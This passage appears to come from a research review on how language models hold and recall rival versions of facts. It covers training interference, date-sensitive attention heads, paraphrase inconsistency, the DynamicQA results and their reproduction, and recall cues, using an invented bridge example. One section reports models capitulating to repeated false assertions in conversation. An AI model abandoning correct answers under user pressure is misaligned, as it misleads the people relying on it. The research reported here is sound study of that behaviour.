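Experiments supported this explanation. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the network's scores, the collapse disappeared. In OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts.

Rival versions are a harder case because they share a subject. The key for the bridge's opening date is the same whether a document gives 1931 or 1941, so the dot product is 1 instead of α. Training on 1941 should therefore damage the stored link to 1931 much more than it damages unrelated facts. Palit and colleagues did not test contradictory facts, so this is only what their simple model implies.

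### Versions tied to a date or a source

The best evidence for context-bound storage comes from facts that change over time. In *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues asked three chat models questions such as who was president of South Korea in a given year. In each model, they found a few attention heads that mattered for these questions but not for questions about facts that stay the same. Disabling these heads lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2, from 22.4% to 19.8% in Qwen1.5 and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3-mini. On unchanging facts, the probability changed by less than one percentage point.

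With these heads disabled, a model often gave an answer that was right for another year. The weights therefore held several versions, and the date in the prompt helped select one. The heads also responded to indirect dates, such as the year of the Athens Olympics. But disabling them removed only part of the models' ability to answer, so other parts of the network must also connect answers to dates.

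These answers were all true at some time, and text about presidents often includes the year. The bridge opened only once, so adding a year to the question would not help a model choose between 1931 and 1941. A model might instead use when it learned each claim. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found some trace of this timing by finetuning Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence, each about different people. A linear classifier trained on the model's activity could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy. After 30 further passes through all the sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

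This signal may help little with contradictory claims, because it mostly reflects when the model learned about a person. In another test, every person appeared in both stages of training but with different questions in each. The classifier identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal. The signal may therefore show that a model recently learned something about the bridge, but not which opening date is newer. The researchers left contradictory statements to future work.

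The evidence is divided on whether models store a claim's source with the claim. The classifier test on reliable and unreliable tags suggested that the model did not. But in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the network held both results, and the agent's name determined which one it gave.

### Frequency and related facts

Pham and colleagues found where two versions compete, but their experiment cannot show why one wins. Each version appeared in one biography, and a person's two biographies were otherwise almost identical, so neither claim frequency nor support from related facts varied. The studies of forgetting and editing also do not compare how these two factors affect rival versions.

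Pham and colleagues' method could be extended to vary both how often each version appears and how well related facts support it. The added version could appear in three or nine biographies for every original one, while other documents supported the original university without saying that the person studied there, for example by mentioning that a former classmate did. Researchers could then switch off the heads for the more frequent version and check how often the other one emerged. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) offers a useful example of how to vary frequency. The researchers generated 10,000 fictional biographies, repeated some of them ten times in training, and then tried to remove information about people from both the frequent and the rare groups.

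The simple model of memory from Palit and colleagues suggests that training on 1941 should act at full strength on the stored opening date, but only weakly on the ferry's closure and the designer's death, which have different keys. The related facts that support 1931 could therefore outlast the directly stated date. They would help restore 1931 only if the model could combine them when answering, which the networks in earlier experiments often failed to do.

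## How a model recalls one version rather than another

Related facts can also enter through the prompt. A user who mentions the ferry when asking about the bridge may get a different year from a user who doesn't, even with the same weights. The prompt can change the outcome of the competition between versions that Pham and colleagues observed in the final layers, and the decoding software then turns the resulting probabilities into an answer.

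### One bridge, three prompts

Suppose a model has stored both opening dates and gives 1941 a probability of 0.7 after the prompt "The bridge opened in". The table compares this neutral prompt with two others. All the probabilities are invented, and the model gives no probability to other years.

| Prompt | 1941 | 1931 | Greedy answer | Share of 1931 at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1941 | 16% |
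| "After the ferry closed, the bridge opened in" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1931 | 69% |
| "A must for every visitor, the bridge opened in" | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1941 | 3% |

With greedy decoding, the neutral prompt makes the model seem to favor the most repeated version, and the ferry prompt makes it seem to favor the version that fits the related facts. Ordinary sampling would produce both versions after either prompt, but some settings exclude the less likely one. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, a hundred samples would all give 1941 after the neutral prompt and 1931 after the ferry prompt.

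In this example, mentioning the ferry multiplies the odds of 1931 by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. An ideal predictor would get that factor from the text:

P(1931 | cue) / P(1941 | cue) = [P(1931) / P(1941)] × [P(cue | 1931) / P(cue | 1941)].

The last ratio is how much more often the cue appears with 1931 than with 1941. The bridge corpus doesn't determine this ratio, because the documents about the ferry never give a date for the opening. The ratio therefore depends on how the network generalizes, and it could be 1 if the network has not connected the ferry to the bridge.

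The prompt "The ferry closed in 1931, and the bridge opened in" contains one of the two answers, so a model could favour 1931 just by copying it. Researchers could check for this by replacing the ferry closure with an unrelated event from the same year, such as a fire at the town hall. If the fire raises the probability of 1931 as much as the ferry closure does, the model isn't using the link between ferry and bridge. The prompt in the table leaves the year out, so the model has to recall it.

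Style may matter less than the third row implies. In Li and colleagues' experiments, newspaper versions kept their average lead over novel versions even when the test statements imitated a novel. A date in the prompt has a clearer effect than style on the recall of facts that change over time, as Park and colleagues found with questions about presidents.

The language of the question matters too. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo could almost always recall in English the facts it recalled in another language, but it failed to recall many of its English facts in the other languages. This shows that the model's access to facts is uneven, but not that it holds rival versions of them, since a model that fails in Arabic may have no Arabic answer at all. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a conflict between versions, in which models received contradictory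 evidence in two languages. A model that already had the right answer in only one of the languages was more likely to choose the correct source when the question was in that language.

### Why rewording can change the answer

Training can directly reward a model for giving different answers to different wordings. Suppose that all 70 documents for 1941 use the wording "The bridge opened in", while all 30 for 1931 use "The bridge was opened to traffic in". If a network's predictions don't depend on the wording, its average loss on the year is at least 0.611, as before. Using the wording can reduce this loss to zero, but the network will then give a different year when a user rephrases the question.

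Elazar and colleagues suggested in 2021 that because Wikipedia and Reddit differ in style and may contradict each other, a model can fit both by linking each answer to the style it appears in. They also measured how often models contradict themselves, using 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y". For each fact with a single answer, they compared the model's predictions for every pair of patterns. The consistency score is the share of pairs with the same prediction.

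BERT-large, the best of the masked models tested, scored 61.1%, even though it only had to choose from a list of candidate answers. With one standard pattern per relation, it was right 48.1% of the time. It gave the right answer to at least one pattern for 65.7% of facts, but to every pattern for only 29.5%. Testing with a single prompt therefore missed some facts the model could recall and overstated how many it could recall reliably.

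A model can contradict itself for reasons other than rival versions in the training text. When asked in three ways where Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman, was born, BERT-large answered Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg. Few documents are likely to say he was born in Madagascar, so the model was probably guessing. It was also less consistent on facts that it got wrong under every wording (48.1%) than on facts that it got right under at least one (65.2%), which suggests that missing knowledge causes some of the inconsistency.

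BERT models were more consistent than RoBERTa and ALBERT, two related families with a smaller share of Wikipedia text in their training data. Elazar and colleagues suspected that the other training sources contradicted Wikipedia or caused the models to forget it, but they did not test this by varying the sources.

A model can also be consistent without knowing the facts. Training BERT-base to give matching predictions for different patterns, without ordinary training at the same time, raised its consistency from 58.2% to 80.8% but lowered its accuracy from 45.6% to 16.9%.

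### Paraphrases and newer models

Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the originals. The models used deterministic decoding, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

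Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but it changed the grades on many individual questions. On TruthfulQA, the strongest model, GPT-4.1, scored 76.3% with the original wording and 73.7% on average across wordings. For 21% of the questions, however, its replies to different wordings received different grades. Across all models and tests, this figure reached 47%. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were generally more stable, and reasoning before answering also helped.

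Answers to the factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different false answers counted as agreement, while a false answer and a refusal counted as disagreement. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a more direct measure, the number of distinct answers to each question. On average, for 15% to 30% of questions, models gave two or more different answers to paraphrases of the same question. *RoParQ* (2025), which uses multiple-choice questions, also found that consistency typically rises with model size but that gaps remain.

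Greedy decoding makes it hard to infer a model's beliefs from these rates. If one wording gives 1941 a probability of 0.51 and 1931 a probability of 0.49, and another wording swaps these probabilities, the answers differ even though each year's probability barely changes.

Faghih and colleagues found that models often failed a question as originally worded but answered at least one paraphrase correctly. They interpret this as knowledge that the original wording didn't retrieve. In some cases, giving credit for a correct answer to any paraphrase added about 30 percentage points to a model's score. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each extra wording gives a model another chance.

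They also had models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers to a set of obscure factual questions, but some mainly became more willing to answer. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### Facts that change and facts in dispute

Paraphrase tests rarely distinguish questions with several versions in the training text from questions with only one. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, built the first systematic dataset of real facts for this purpose. It has three groups:

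- 2,500 questions about static facts, which had no recorded edits on Wikidata.
- 2,495 questions about temporal facts, which had more than one edit.
- 694 questions about disputable facts, from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes.

The edits stand in for the number of versions in the training text, which the researchers could not count.

To measure a model's uncertainty, they sampled ten answers to each question and used a second model to group answers with the same meaning. With V groups, each with a total probability p(g), the *semantic entropy* is approximately

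−(1/V) Σ log p(g).

A high value is weak evidence of closely matched versions, although it is meant to show that several meanings compete. This formula gives every group equal weight, however unlikely the group is. Two groups with probabilities of 0.5 each give a value of 0.69, while groups with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31 if both appear in the sample. Longer answers also tend to raise the value, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

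The researchers then added a Wikipedia passage to the prompt. In half the cases, they had replaced the answer in the passage with a competing one. They call a model *persuaded* if its answer changes to match the passage. The table gives their results for three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Measure and model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy without a passage, Llama-2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
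| Semantic entropy without a passage, Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Semantic entropy without a passage, Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Persuaded, Llama-2 | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Persuaded, Mistral | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Persuaded, Qwen2 | 61% | 45% | 60% |

The paper's abstract reports greater internal conflict for temporal and disputable facts, but the entropy results are mixed. Llama-2 was slightly less uncertain about temporal facts than static ones, and Qwen2 was about equally uncertain about static and disputable facts. The persuasion results are clearer, since all three models accepted passages about static facts most often. One might expect models to be easier to persuade about temporal and disputable facts, because a model that has learned two versions of a fact already gives the rival version some probability.

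However, for the altered passages about temporal facts, the researchers used software to find a similar person, place or thing as the substitute. These passages therefore tested whether the model would accept a new answer, rather than whether it would switch to a second version it had already stored. The passages about disputable facts gave one of two answers that editors had disagreed about, which is closer to testing which stored version the model recalls.

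Semantic entropy also failed to predict how far a passage shifted the model's answers. Among Llama-2's temporal facts, the correlation between the two was 0.003. The number of edits was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27, but it still left most of the variation unexplained.

### What a later reproduction changed

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. They again found that models accepted passages about static facts most often, and saw no general tendency for temporal and disputable facts to have higher semantic entropy. In the original figures, all three models were persuaded more often on disputable facts than on temporal ones, but in the reproduction only Qwen2 was.

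They also found an error in the original code, which had compared answers given without a passage to both the real answer and the substitute. After they corrected it, the three models' accuracy on static and temporal facts without a passage was still only 12% to 23%. So in many cases, the passage may have supplied an answer the model lacked rather than overriding one it had.

The label "temporal" is doubtful too. Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had an edit count of just two. Some edits may be corrections or synonyms, and the questions include who directed a film, which doesn't change with time.

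Dey and colleagues compared DynamicQA with MuLan, a 2024 dataset that identifies changeable facts by the type of relation. The MuLan paper had concluded that changeable facts are easier to update than stable ones, the opposite of what Marjanović and colleagues found. When Dey and colleagues applied the DynamicQA measures to MuLan, changeable facts were again easier to update. Llama-2, for example, was persuaded on 80% of changeable facts, compared with 70% of stable facts that have a single answer. But among three sizes of Gemma 3, only the middle-sized model updated changeable facts more readily.

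*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, repeats the earlier conclusion that models are harder to correct on changeable facts, but Dey and colleagues' results make it safer to treat the question as unresolved. Neither dataset records how often each version appeared in training or how consistent it was with related facts, so neither can show which of these affects how hard a model is to correct.

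### Answers that seem lost

A model can stop giving a correct answer without any change to its weights. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly under two wordings, then repeatedly told it that a particular false answer was right. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer in 300 of 313 cases.

A controlled follow-up used 46 of these conversations and ended each with the same question, varying only what came before it. The model answered correctly in 16 cases after the full conversation, and in 42 when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The same test did not show a reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

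Changing the wording of the question had a much less certain effect. In a related test on 47 conversations, Llama gave 24 correct answers to the original wording and 29 to a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that a correct answer can return when the misleading conversation is removed, but not that rewording the question is enough to restore it.

Models' answers also depended on how the conversation presented the false claim. Across 167 cases, models repeated the false answer 70 times when the conversation history asserted it, but 13 times when the history presented it as an unverified quotation. In the Negation Neglect experiments, warnings likewise had much more effect in a prompt than in training documents.

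Reasoning can also recover answers that a model fails to give directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that its tests classed as stored but not directly recallable, compared with at most 20% of those classed as not stored. This gap is better evidence of improved recall than a higher overall score would be, although a model may sometimes work out the answer from other stored facts.

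*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested a simpler aid, giving the model the first token of the correct answer. This recovered about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also recover, but only 27% to 34% of the others. The token reveals part of the answer, so some recoveries may be guesses. A fair test of rival versions would supply the first token of each in turn, since a cue might recover the false version as easily as the true one.

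Recovering an old version is also different from preferring it, as Slocum and colleagues' model showed with the baking temperature.

### Testing adoption with several prompts

Because the version a model recalls depends on the prompt, two studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions. A study that uses only "The bridge opened in" could find that the model recalls the more frequent version, while one that uses only the ferry prompt could find that it recalls the version more consistent with related facts.

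One solution is to count a version as adopted only if the model gives it under every wording. *Task Matters* (2025) uses such a test, requiring a model to give the same answer to all prompt variants under greedy decoding and to reject the alternative. It treats the results as a conservative lower bound on what the model believes. The test is a sensible way to find stable beliefs, but it would exclude the bridge and other questions on which the versions compete closely.

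To answer those questions, researchers need the probability of each version under each prompt, summed over the different ways of expressing that version. They should keep neutral prompts separate from prompts that mention related facts. If the probability of 1931 averages well above 0.3 across many neutral wordings, and is higher than in a model trained without the documents about the ferry and the designer, those facts have changed what the model recalls unaided. If it rises only when a prompt mentions the ferry, the model can use the related fact but doesn't do so by default. Averaging the two kinds of prompt together would hide this difference.

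Questions about implied facts, such as the bridge's age in 1961, need similar care. Each question should start a new conversation, because otherwise the model can make its second answer agree with its first. Even then, a model that recalls 1941 with a probability of 0.7 and 1931 with 0.3 will sometimes contradict itself. If sampling picks a year independently for each question, the two answers agree with probability

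0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

With greedy decoding, the same model's answers would always agree if its probabilities for the two years were the same under both questions. Sampled answers may therefore contradict each other only because both versions are available to the model. If the model usually gives 1941 when asked for the date but usually calculates the bridge's age from 1931, it is recalling different versions for the two questions. To rule out an arithmetic mistake, researchers can put the opening date in the prompt and check that the model calculates the age correctly.
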